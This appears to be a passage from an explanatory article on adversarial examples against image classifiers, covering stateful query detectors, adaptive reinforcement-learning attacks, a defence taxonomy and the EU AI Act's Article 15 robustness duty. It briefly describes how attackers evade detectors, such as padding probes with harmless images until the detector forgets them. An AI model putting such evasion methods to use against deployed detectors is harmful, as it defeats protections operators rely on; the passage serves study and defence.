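A model's decision boundary stays fixed while someone probes it, but the system around the model can respond. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that after a first alarm, the system could make its detector more sensitive for a while, tighten the rate limits or block the user. Most honest users would then notice the stricter rules only during an attack.

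Attackers can also learn a fixed rule. The detector in their test stored only the last 50 queries, so an attacker could send harmless images between probes until the earlier probes were no longer stored. They report that the attack almost always succeeded when the gaps were long enough. However, the attacker has to guess how many queries the detector stores, and a guess that is too low triggers the detector.

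In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) let both the attacker and the defender learn. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward. It adjusts the length of its probes, the size of its steps and the disguises it applies to each image in response to what the target returns. It got past Blacklight without receiving any refusals, which the earlier adapted attacks had needed. The group's own detector, which also learns, fully withstood those earlier attacks.

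Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that defences which respond to queries are necessary but not sufficient, and that a fixed one will eventually fail against an attacker who adapts. Their experiments support this for image classifiers but don't show that criminals attack this way, although they expect that real attackers "will compute gradients after all". A defence that keeps changing also makes it harder for the operator to explain to an honest user why the system refused a picture today that it accepted yesterday.

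### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reports that stronger attacks have defeated many proposed defences, and that detecting adversarial examples has proved as hard as resisting them. It lists three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that no change within a set size limit can alter a network's answer. The first tools could handle only small networks, and later ones still don't work well on large models or with some types of calculation. All three approaches reduce accuracy somewhat and need extra computing power, so the taxonomy describes building models that are both robust and accurate as an open problem. Its guidance is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

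These three approaches all focus on the model, a habit that Eykholt and colleagues criticise. They counted 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM toolbox, and every one modifies the model or filters its inputs. Yet the taxonomy's real-world examples involve masks, wigs and cropped pictures. A model trained to resist small changes to each pixel is not guaranteed to resist any of these.

In the European Union, some operators will have a legal duty to deal with adversarial examples. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the article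 calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". That wording covers monitoring and repair as well as robust training.

The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It calls for solutions that suit the circumstances and risks, and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and want the technical standards to bring the legal terms closer to the terms used in machine-learning research. Until such standards exist, a provider can't be sure which test result would be enough.

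The duty has been postponed and doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it will start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary spam filter would probably not count as high-risk under either annex, so the choice of defences for products like Proofpoint's will remain largely commercial.
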